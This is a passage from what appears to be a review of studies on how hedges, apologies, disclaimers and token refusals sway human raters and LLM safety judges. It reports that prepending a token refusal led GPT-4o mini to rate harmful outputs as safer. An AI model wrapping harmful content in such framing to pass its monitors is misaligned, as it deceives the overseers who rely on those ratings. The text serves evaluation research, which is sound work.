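The second view therefore depends heavily on which judge a developer uses. All the judges in the 2025 experiment date from 2023 or 2024, as does GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable judge in the 2026 experiment. Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred apologies, but the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly reacted to the token refusal. We can't measure the improvement from these figures, because one experiment compared pairs of responses and the other labelled single responses. Caution could even count against a response. When a disclaimer was added, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught harmful responses it had previously missed, and it missed no new ones.

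The judge's instructions also matter. GPT-4o mini's usual instructions already included a warning that a refusal followed by usable harmful detail is unsafe, similar to the warnings in *Safety Mid-Training* and *When Do Model Internals Help?*, but the token refusal still led it to rate harmful outputs as safer. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content cut the effect to about a tenth.

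The effect also varied with the kind of harm. Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that the token refusal reversed 46% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 29% of those on physical harm, but none of the 17 on malware and hacking. They suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. Dangerous household advice is written in prose, so it might be among the easier kinds of harm to disguise.

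### Do people trust a modest chatbot more?

Human safety raters may not behave like these judges, but one study tested whether modest language makes people trust an AI system more. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game of working out which words on a board fit a clue, with simulated help from a language model. The help was worded to express low, medium or high uncertainty, with phrases ranging from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". People trusted the medium-uncertainty version most and were most satisfied with it, whether or not the help was accurate.

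This result counts against the first view, which predicts that people would trust the most confident version most. It only partly supports the second view. If people trust a moderately hedged helper more even when its help is poor, some of that trust is undeserved. But people also performed best with the moderately hedged version, so they may have trusted it because it was more useful.

Other research suggests that people respond badly to strong expressions of doubt. In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), a Chinese experiment on the "dual effects" of expressing uncertainty, 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a chatbot. When the chatbot's statements were highly uncertain, people trusted both the content and the source less. They also perceived more risk and less benefit, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt reassured them. But they talked to the chatbot for longer,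 apparently because they wanted more information. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), first-person hedges made people less likely to agree with an AI system.

These results are compatible if a little doubt makes a chatbot seem thoughtful but a lot makes it seem ignorant. People can also trust a chatbot more without accepting its answer. Someone might think better of a chatbot for admitting that it isn't sure of a capital city and still look the capital up, as most players in the trivia game did. A safety rater who asks whether the model behaved responsibly is judging something closer to its character, so modest wording might improve the safety rating even if it makes the facts less convincing.

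A small experiment in Hanoi seems at first to show that hesitant wording can make wrong answers more persuasive. Nguyen and Do (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 151 economics students a multiple-choice question about a passage on Hollywood. One group saw an AI answer that assertively recommended the wrong option, and another saw the same recommendation hedged with phrases such as "not fully certain".

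| What students saw before answering | Students | Chose the AI's wrong option | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wrong answer | 49 | 35% | 45% |
| Hedged wrong answer | 30 | 40% | 30% |
| No AI output | 42 | 40% | 36% |

Nguyen and Do suggest that the students may have read the hedges as intellectual humility, which made the AI seem more trustworthy. Their data can't support this, because the difference between 35% and 40% is well within chance. With groups this small, hedging could plausibly have reduced the share choosing the wrong option by as much as 17 percentage points or increased it by as much as 27.

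The last row shows students who answered before seeing any AI output. Just as many of them chose the wrong option as in the hedged group, so there's no sign that the hedged answer persuaded anyone. After these 42 students saw the assertive answer, the share choosing its wrong option rose from 40% to 64%, but no group answered both before and after seeing a hedged answer. The experiment also used only one question, and the researchers didn't check how much attention students paid to the AI. At most, the experiment shows that hedging doesn't reliably protect people from a wrong answer.

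### Apologies after a mistake

Unlike an apology for refusing, an apology for an error draws attention to a fault that the rater might have missed. If it still improves the rater's opinion of the model, humble language has a considerable effect on that opinion.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot that had got a booking time wrong, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to a young woman who liked problem-solving. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and the empathic one acknowledged how the error might have affected the user.

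People liked explanatory apologies best overall and rote ones least. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathetic apology, perhaps because the explanatory one attributed the bias to stereotypes in the training data, which some people took as an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented citation. The explanatory apology there said that the chatbot generates text from patterns without checking it, which gave people little reason to believe the replacement citation.

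People also said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer if it had got a booking time wrong than if it had invented a source or given biased advice. So they didn't treat every error as something a good apology could fix.

In every case the chatbot corrected the error straight after apologising, and the user in the story was satisfied. People also had to choose between apologies and could not choose a response without one. The experiment therefore shows which apologies people like, but not whether an apology makes a bad answer seem better.

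In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a second "expert" chatbot or a webpage corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well.

But people who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. They gave it similarly higher marks for expertise. One participant said that Drew's willingness to correct itself "makes him appear more honest". Drew made the same mistake in all three groups, so people gave it credit for how the mistake came to light.

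Some of that credit was deserved, since a chatbot that corrects itself eventually gives the right information. Drew also made a mistake in every group, so we can't tell whether self-correction fully protected its reputation. Sen and Lee cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none. If raters react the same way, they might prefer the visibly hesitant bleach advice, with its "wait, no, chlorine gas", to the plain version that was right from the start.

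Apologies seem to do less for a system that keeps making mistakes. In robot research cited by Sen and Lee, no apology, explanation, denial or promise fully restored people's trust after repeated failures. Systems that demonstrably improved ended up with more trust than they started with. So people do take accuracy into account if they see enough of a system's record.

An apology may also repair some impressions more easily than others. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, reviewed research on apologies from AI systems and found mixed results. In one early experiment, an apology made a robot likeable again but did less to restore people's opinion of its intelligence. If that pattern holds, an apology would help a model more with raters who judge its intentions than with raters who check its facts.

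Harland and colleagues also point out that people can learn from a good apology what a system can't do, and so rely on it less in future. That benefit depends on people using the system again. Safety raters seldom follow one model for long, so an apology can improve a model's rating even if the model later repeats the mistake.

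## Third view: expressed doubt helps raters when it is accurate

Trusting hedged answers less makes sense if they are wrong more often than other answers. On the third view, raters who do this usually interpret the hedge correctly, and problems arise when a model's hedges don't match how likely its answers are to be wrong. The remedy would then be to fix the model's hedging, because raters who learned to ignore hedges would lose useful information.

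### The same habit with better and worse hedges

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These figures, combined with the error rates for hedged and unhedged answers, imply that about 444 of every 1,000 answers were wrong and 172 contained a hedge. Suppose a rater who can't check facts rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest. The table shows how this rater would do with the models' own hedges, and with the same number of hedges placed on different answers.

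| Where the 172 hedges fall | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Right verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on wrong answers | 172 | 0 | 728 |
| Where the models put them | 110 | 62 | 604 |
| At random | 76 | 96 | 536 |

A rater who ignored the hedges and accepted everything would get 556 verdicts right. Rejecting hedged answers does slightly better than this with the models' own hedges, even though it means rejecting 62 correct answers. The rater follows the same rule in every row, so the whole difference between 536 and 728 comes from which answers are hedged.

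Accurate doubt can mean good calibration, where expressed confidence matches how often the AI is right, or good discrimination, where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AI that is right half the time and claims to be 50% sure of everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. If it claims to be 90% sure whenever it is right and 70% sure whenever it is wrong, it is overconfident on average, but anyone who learns the pattern can spot every mistake.

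Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The wording in Sadi and colleagues' data had an AUC of 0.56.

### What the wording leaves out

A model's internal probabilities often convey more about its errors than its wording does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured three models' confidence using the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They had 122 people read the models' answers, with the usual explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The table gives the AUC for the models' confidence and for people's estimates, which measures how well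 each distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, especially on the exam questions. The choice of questions may have contributed to this overestimate, because the researchers picked questions that covered the models' whole range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. But the overestimate doesn't explain the low AUC, which measures only how the readers ranked the answers.

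Another 179 people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am sure". Their trust rose with each level of confidence. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than bare answers of about nine words. The extra text didn't help them find errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, which is no real difference.

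The length effect weakens one piece of evidence for the first view. Hosking and colleagues' cautious outputs were shorter and more hedged, so the crowdworkers may have distrusted them partly because they were short.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the existing ratings where the two matched, such as those for an answer worded "I am not sure" to which the model had assigned a low probability. In this subset, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, so nobody used a system whose hedges were reliable throughout. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges even more.

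Matching the wording didn't help people answer the exam questions. Across the exam experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Raters have an easier job in this respect, because they can reject a doubtful answer without having to find a better one.

### Random hedges on medical answers

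In *I’m Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges that carried no information. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The last group had no AI.

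| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
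| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement, confidence and willingness to use the AI, and significantly raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker, non-significant effects on agreement, confidence and accuracy. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's own limits (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question. This may explain why the first-person wording made people more wary.

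The random hedges seem to have made people more accurate by reminding them to check. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34% of people said they had searched the internet themselves, compared with 23% when it had none. Searching was a good idea here because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss. The people without AI, nearly all of whom searched, gave the most correct answers.

Within each group, people did worse with hedged answers than with unhedged ones when the AI was right. With a first-person hedge, they were three or four percentage points less likely to get the question right when the AI was right, and eight points more likely when it was wrong. With an impersonal hedge, they were 12 points less likely when the AI was right and 15 points more likely when it was wrong. The drop doesn't show up in the group averages because people in these groups were especially ready to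 accept correct answers that had no hedge.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are rough. If they hold, a random first-person hedge helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time, and an impersonal one only when it is wrong more than about 43%. The AI in Kim and colleagues' study was wrong half the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same hedges would probably do more harm than good.

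The participants were also more careful than many raters would be. The researchers recruited workers with strong track records and excluded 38% of the responses under preset rules, including attention and speed checks. A rater with three minutes for a pair of answers has less time to look something up after reading a hedge.

### One hedge, two ways of placing it

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, tests the third view most directly because it keeps the wording of the hedge the same and changes only where it appears. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24, many of which look alike. The person can't see which piece the AI picked.

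In the experiment, 210 people read records of these conversations and decided whether to accept the AI's latest move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
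| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped, and well-placed hedges helped further. With both, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

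The researchers added the accurate hedges themselves, using the correct answers to place them on 36 wrong moves, about half of the total. Acceptance of those moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Acceptance of correct moves fell slightly, but not significantly. No correct move had a hedge in this version, so the result doesn't show how people treat hedged correct answers.

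For the other hedged version, the researchers asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added the same hedge when its answer was spread over many pieces. People thought the AI sounded about equally unsure in the two versions (57 and 59 out of 100). But the gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong moves was 27 points smaller with the AI's own hedges, a significant difference. This suggests that hedges help people find errors only when they appear in the right places.

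Of the moves the AI hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so its hedges were hardly better than random ones. Hedges made people less likely to accept both wrong moves (acceptance fell from 57% to 41%) and correct ones (from 87% to 49%). Kim and colleagues' participants could respond to a random hedge by searching the web, but people judging the puzzle had nothing to look up, so a misplaced hedge mostly led them to reject good moves.

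Hedging only some answers may also lead people to accept unhedged errors, because they may take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is right. With the AI's own hedges, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when no moves were hedged. But Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for this rise and found no significant differences in acceptance between the two versions.

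Other figures don't support the idea either. When the researchers placed the hedges accurately, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%. In the medical experiment, people who saw some first-person hedges were also better at rejecting unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. Seeing hedges may have made people more careful in general.

The accurately hedged version was more useful than the original messages, but people found the interaction less smooth, rating it 3.29 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for the originals. Most of that drop came from adding the description, which alone lowered the rating to 3.38. A developer who chose the version rated smoothest would have picked the original messages, which left people unable to spot a mistake.

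### Confidence labels

An AI can also show its confidence in a label beside the answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on half of the puzzles.

The confidence label was accurate on eight puzzles, showing high confidence when the advice was right or low confidence when it was wrong. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. The researchers reversed the labels on seven other puzzles, and accuracy there rose by only 2 points. The remaining five puzzles had the middle confidence label.

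Reversed labels did harm mainly by making people reject good advice. One index measured this among people whose first answer was wrong and who then got correct advice. A value above 1 means more of them kept the wrong answer than switched to the right one. The index was 0.54 with accurate labels and 6.29 with reversed ones. A similar index for people who started with the right answer and got wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46, but most of them kept their answer even when the AI was confidently wrong.

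Some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the ones with accurate labels may have been easier to improve on. Still, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) also suggests that expressed doubt helps when it is accurate. In that study, overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice, and underconfident AI led them to reject correct advice. People who were helped to recognise overconfidence accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their results didn't improve.

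People can learn to adjust if they find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people animations of moving dots, each with an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score. People guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time.

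| The AI's confidence scores | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher scores on wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

Confidence scores that were uniformly too high or too low did no lasting harm, because they still separated right answers from wrong ones. Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw them were still at 60% accuracy or below, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. So for raters who get feedback, it matters more that scores separate right answers from wrong ones than that they are perfectly calibrated. Raters without feedback can't learn to correct for miscalibrated scores, so an overconfident model still misleads them.

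### Showing which part is doubtful

Readers can't tell from a single hedge at the start of a long answer which claim to worry about. More detailed displays are meant to fix this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three of them with a plain answer, using eight hard medical questions and 192 people. One display gave a score for the whole answer, one broke the answer into arguments and scored each, and one highlighted individual words in shades of red.

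None of the displays made people more accurate. People answered 65.7% of questions correctly with no display, 61.7% with a single score, 64.6% with scored arguments and 64.8% with highlighted words, and the differences were not significant. But the displays did change how people behaved. Highlighted words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With scored arguments, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%.

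One participant explained that there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. A detailed breakdown of doubt can make it look as though somebody has already checked the answer. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges had the opposite effect and led to more searching.

On the third view, accuracy didn't improve because the scores were unreliable. They came from the model's own statements about its confidence and from its word probabilities, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select for answers where these were accurate. They note that such estimates often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. So the experiment shows that adding detail to unreliable estimates doesn't improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether detailed and reliable estimates would. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how doubt was estimated, so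 their effects don't come from the level of detail alone.

### What is left of the first two views

Some of the evidence for the first view is weaker once the accuracy of the hedges is considered. Players in the trivia game rarely relied on hedged answers, which helped them when Marvin hedged only its wrong answers. In the puzzle experiment, people were also right to trust hedged moves less.

Hosking and colleagues' result is harder to explain away. Their crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in the cautious text, where the researchers themselves had found the fewest. A defender of the third view could reply that sounding unsure is normally a useful sign of error, and that the researchers broke this link by telling models to sound unsure. That is a fair defence of the crowdworkers' instincts, but their job was to check the facts. A developer pays for ratings to learn something that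 the model's wording doesn't already show. If raters simply mark down whatever sounds doubtful, the developer learns only where the model hedged.

Accurate hedges also don't help raters catch errors that have no hedge, which are most of the errors in Sadi and colleagues' data. People also still prefer confident advice. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated the usefulness of highly confident advice at 2.48 out of 4 and that of hesitant advice at 1.87. Whether the confidence was accurate made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). If developers train on ratings like these, they may teach a model to drop even its accurate hedges, unless they also reward calibration.

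The third view barely weakens the second view's evidence about LLM judges. If most apologetic responses are safe, an apology is useful to someone who has seen only the first line. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges had the whole response, so the added apology could give them no further information about its content. The same is true of the token refusal that led GPT-4o mini to pass harmful text. Such sentences are also easy to add to harmful responses, and the more often people add them, the less useful they are as a sign of safety.

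Less evidence supports the idea that people trust a model more when it sounds modest. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether the AI seemed competent, well-meaning and honest. The average rating was 3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones, and the differences were not significant. A few participants suspected that the AI hedged to seem thoughtful or to avoid blame, but most of those who saw hedges thought it had trouble answering the question.

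## Do findings about accuracy hold for safety ratings?

In the experiments so far, most participants judged whether an answer was true or whether to trust it, not whether it was harmful. Hosking and colleagues left out harmfulness because it was too rare, and the apology tests on harmful responses used LLM judges.

No published experiment seems to have randomly added hedges, apologies or disclaimers to AI responses and asked human raters whether the responses were safe. AI companies may have run one privately. In the closest match, a small exploratory study called *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer, one at the end in ordinary or bold type, or one in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted the passage, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had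 influenced them.

The placement of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 among those who saw the banner, so the ratings probably didn't measure influence very well. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in it, which fits the second view, but no participants rated harm.

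### When a warning makes an answer safer

A warning can make an answer less dangerous, even though a hedge can't make a false statement true. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. One answer gives the usual maximum of 4 grams. A second version adds that this may be too much for someone who has liver disease or takes other medicines containing paracetamol, and suggests asking a pharmacist. If 50 of 1,000 readers have one of these risks and the warning leads 20 of them to ask a pharmacist first, 30 people are left in danger instead of 50, so a rater would be right to call the second version safer.

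Suppose someone asks how to get into an elderly neighbour's bank account, and the model gives instructions that would work, below the line "This is for information only and may be inaccurate." The disclaimer gives readers who intend to steal no reason to stop, so it doesn't reduce the number of thefts. A rater who judges the response safer because of the disclaimer is wrong.

The paracetamol warning works because the person at risk reads it. The disclaimer can't warn the neighbour, who never sees it. Self-harm is a harder case because the reader is the person at risk but may not want protection.

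If raters judge harm the way they judge error, they will give the more hesitant version a lower rating in both examples. That would be a mistake with the paracetamol answer, but it would help them rate the bank instructions correctly. If they instead mistake caution for safety, they will rate the paracetamol answer correctly and be too lenient with the instructions. Either habit can therefore improve some safety ratings and worsen others, which doesn't happen when raters judge only whether a claim is true.

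Tone can also be part of the harm. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety test from a consortium of companies and universities. Its examples of unsafe responses include telling someone that running an online scam "definitely is a good idea". Changing "definitely" to "possibly" would weaken the encouragement, and a rater could reasonably see less harm in it. Researchers studying the effect of tone would mistake that change in rating for bias unless they had allowed for it.

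### What raters' instructions leave open

Tone can influence raters most when they decide for themselves what counts as harm. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and choose the more harmful of two responses, largely letting them use their own intuitions about harm. About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data, so a few people's reactions to an apology could have greatly affected it.

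A narrower question leaves less room for hedging or apology to distort a safety rating. An apology, for example, has little bearing on whether a message contains a threat. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked narrow questions of this kind when they trained a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules. They showed each participant one rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". The participant tried to make Sparrow break the rule and then reported whether it had.

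Hedges and apologies could more easily affect ratings on some of Sparrow's other rules. One forbids financial advice but allows general answers about investment, so "this isn't financial advice" could sway a rater in a close case. Another forbids claims to have feelings, and a strict rater might count "I'm sorry" as a violation. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that raters didn't always agree, partly because some requirements were ambiguous.

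Under the MLCommons guidelines that Vidgen and colleagues used, raters mark a response unsafe if any part of it is unsafe, so a disclaimer can't cancel out the bank instructions. But raters are also not supposed to mark a response unsafe merely because it isn't clearly safe. That gives an unsure rater a reason to pass the response, and a careful tone might encourage this.

Under the instructions in Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, annotators judge only what the response contains, and usable help counts even if it is "caveated, or wrapped in a disclaimer". Karne also reprints the rule for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under which a warning doesn't excuse harmful behaviour alongside it. Both rules suit the bank instructions. Neither would give credit for the paracetamol warning, because the reader gets the requested dose with or without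 it.

For some topics, MLCommons later adopted almost the opposite rule. In *AILuminate* (2025), the next version of its benchmark, medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if the response includes a disclaimer anywhere and fails if it doesn't. Raters must ignore whether the advice appears to be true, so a dangerously high dose would pass if it came with a disclaimer.

Under this rule, a hedge decides the rating for reasons unrelated to the rater's psychology. Many ordinary answers would also fail it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports disclaimers on only 2.5% of language models' answers about medication safety and drug interactions.

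For violent crime, weapons and self-harm, *AILuminate* instead has raters ask whether the response enables, encourages or endorses the harm. A rater who moves from medical questions to weapons must stop treating a disclaimer as proof that a response is acceptable. Some raters might keep doing so, especially when they work quickly.

Raters can record tone without basing their verdict on it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first coded whether a response delivered what the user had requested, regardless of whether it claimed to refuse. For responses that didn't comply, they then coded apologies and hedges separately. Two coders agreed on whether the response complied for all 100 responses in a test sample. Both coders had co-written the paper and refined the categories over three rounds of practice, so ordinary raters would probably agree less often.

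None of the 77 refusals in that sample contained a hedge, so a hedge is a poor sign that one of these models has refused. Apologies may still remind raters of refusals.

### People and LLM judges rate refusals differently

The strongest evidence that apologies raise safety ratings comes from LLM judges, so it matters whether people react the same way. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared human votes with judgments by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a request and vote for the better of two answers.

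Pasch used a trained classifier to find refusals and disclaimers. An ethical refusal cites harm or a similar concern, while a technical refusal cites a limitation such as no access to current news. The table shows how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, compared with an ordinary answer. The figures control for length, similarity to the request, and whether the competing response had the same features.

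| Type of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Technical refusal | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | −6 points | −5 points | −11 points |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | −9 points | −6 points | −12 points |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, and both LLM judges did the reverse. Ethical refusals had a win rate of 8% among users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama 3. These win rates are less informative than the reversal, because they differ partly in how often users and the LLMs called ties. Users called a tie on 41% of the ethical refusals, GPT-4o on 19% and Llama 3 on 15%.

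Disclaimers didn't help a response with any of the three. The LLM judges seem to have favored refusals on ethical grounds, but not careful wording in general. That fits the earlier finding that a token refusal misled LLM judges more than a disclaimer did.

In these votes, users chose the better answer, not the safer one. They had written the requests and presumably wanted answers, so they could have thought a refusal was safe and still voted against it. A paid safety rater has less reason to be annoyed by a refusal. Pasch's results therefore don't show that people would ignore an apology when rating safety, but they make it risky to assume people would react as the LLM judges did.

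Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came closer to a safety rating by asking people to rate, among other things, how well the model had handled the ethical issues. They gave 480 people requests along with a harmless or malicious reason for making them. Each response was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague answer without usable details, or a full answer.

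Response type strongly predicted that rating, even after the researchers accounted for the user's motive. People preferred full answers, including when playing a malicious user. Of the responses that held something back, they liked the vague answer best, and it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The vague answer contained no apology or explicit refusal, so people evidently didn't need either to find a response acceptable.

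But a vague answer also gives people more information than a flat refusal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of manner from the effect of content. The participants also rated the model as its users, and unlike a safety rater, someone playing a thief has a reason to dislike refusals.

### Experts disagree about harm too

To show that a cue makes raters miss harm, researchers need to know which responses are harmful. Safety experts can't always settle that the way fact-checkers can usually settle a factual question, such as whether a mixture gives off chlorine.

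In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide, but their agreement was only between 0.09 and 0.30 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

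More practice with the scoring guide might not have fixed this. In interviews, the psychiatrists described approaches that variously emphasised safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Tone is a legitimate concern under some of these approaches. Jafari and colleagues point out that someone in distress may feel rejected by a generic disclaimer and a refusal to engage. A psychiatrist who marks down such a response may be identifying a real harm.

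Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), an LLM judge's safety ratings aligned strongly with the consensus of experienced clinicians. For MLCommons, Vidgen and colleagues had three trained raters label 1,320 responses as unsafe or not, and all three agreed on 85% of them. The team had deliberately written clear-cut requests, which probably made agreement easier.

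In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied less obvious cases by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about requests of medium to high harm. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, but raters' measured traits explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with about 27% for features of the requests. The raters didn't see any responses, so the tone of responses played no part in their disagreement. Tone might influence raters more in this middle range, where content alone doesn't settle the rating.

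### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would start with harmful and harmless responses that experts had labeled before anyone added a cue. The main analysis would use only the responses on which the experts agreed. An automatic filter wouldn't be accurate enough for this. When Vidgen and colleagues checked 660 responses that the filter Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, their raters found that only 358 were.

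The researchers would then write plain, confident, hedged, apologetic and visibly hesitant versions of each response, keeping the instructions or advice identical. Earlier tests combined regret with a claim to refuse, so the apologetic version should say only "I'm sorry", and a separate version should say "I can't help with that". Experts would also need to check the finished versions. If a cue changes the actual danger, as the paracetamol warning does, the researchers should analyse that response separately.

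Each rater would see a random mix of versions, but never two of the same response, and would label each one safe or unsafe under a written rule. Giving some raters the "any unsafe part" rule and others no definition of harm would show whether clearer instructions reduce the effect. LLM judges could label the same responses, which would show how well they predict human reactions.

Suppose raters miss 10% of harmful responses in the plain version, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of ratings of harmful responses needed for each version:

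n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the two percentages would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small effects takes far more ratings.

| Missed-harm rate, plain version | Missed-harm rate with the cue | Harmful ratings needed per version |
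|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,830 |

The last row is a realistic possibility. Changing only the tone had an effect of about that size on GPT-4o mini, and a similar effect on people would be easy to miss.

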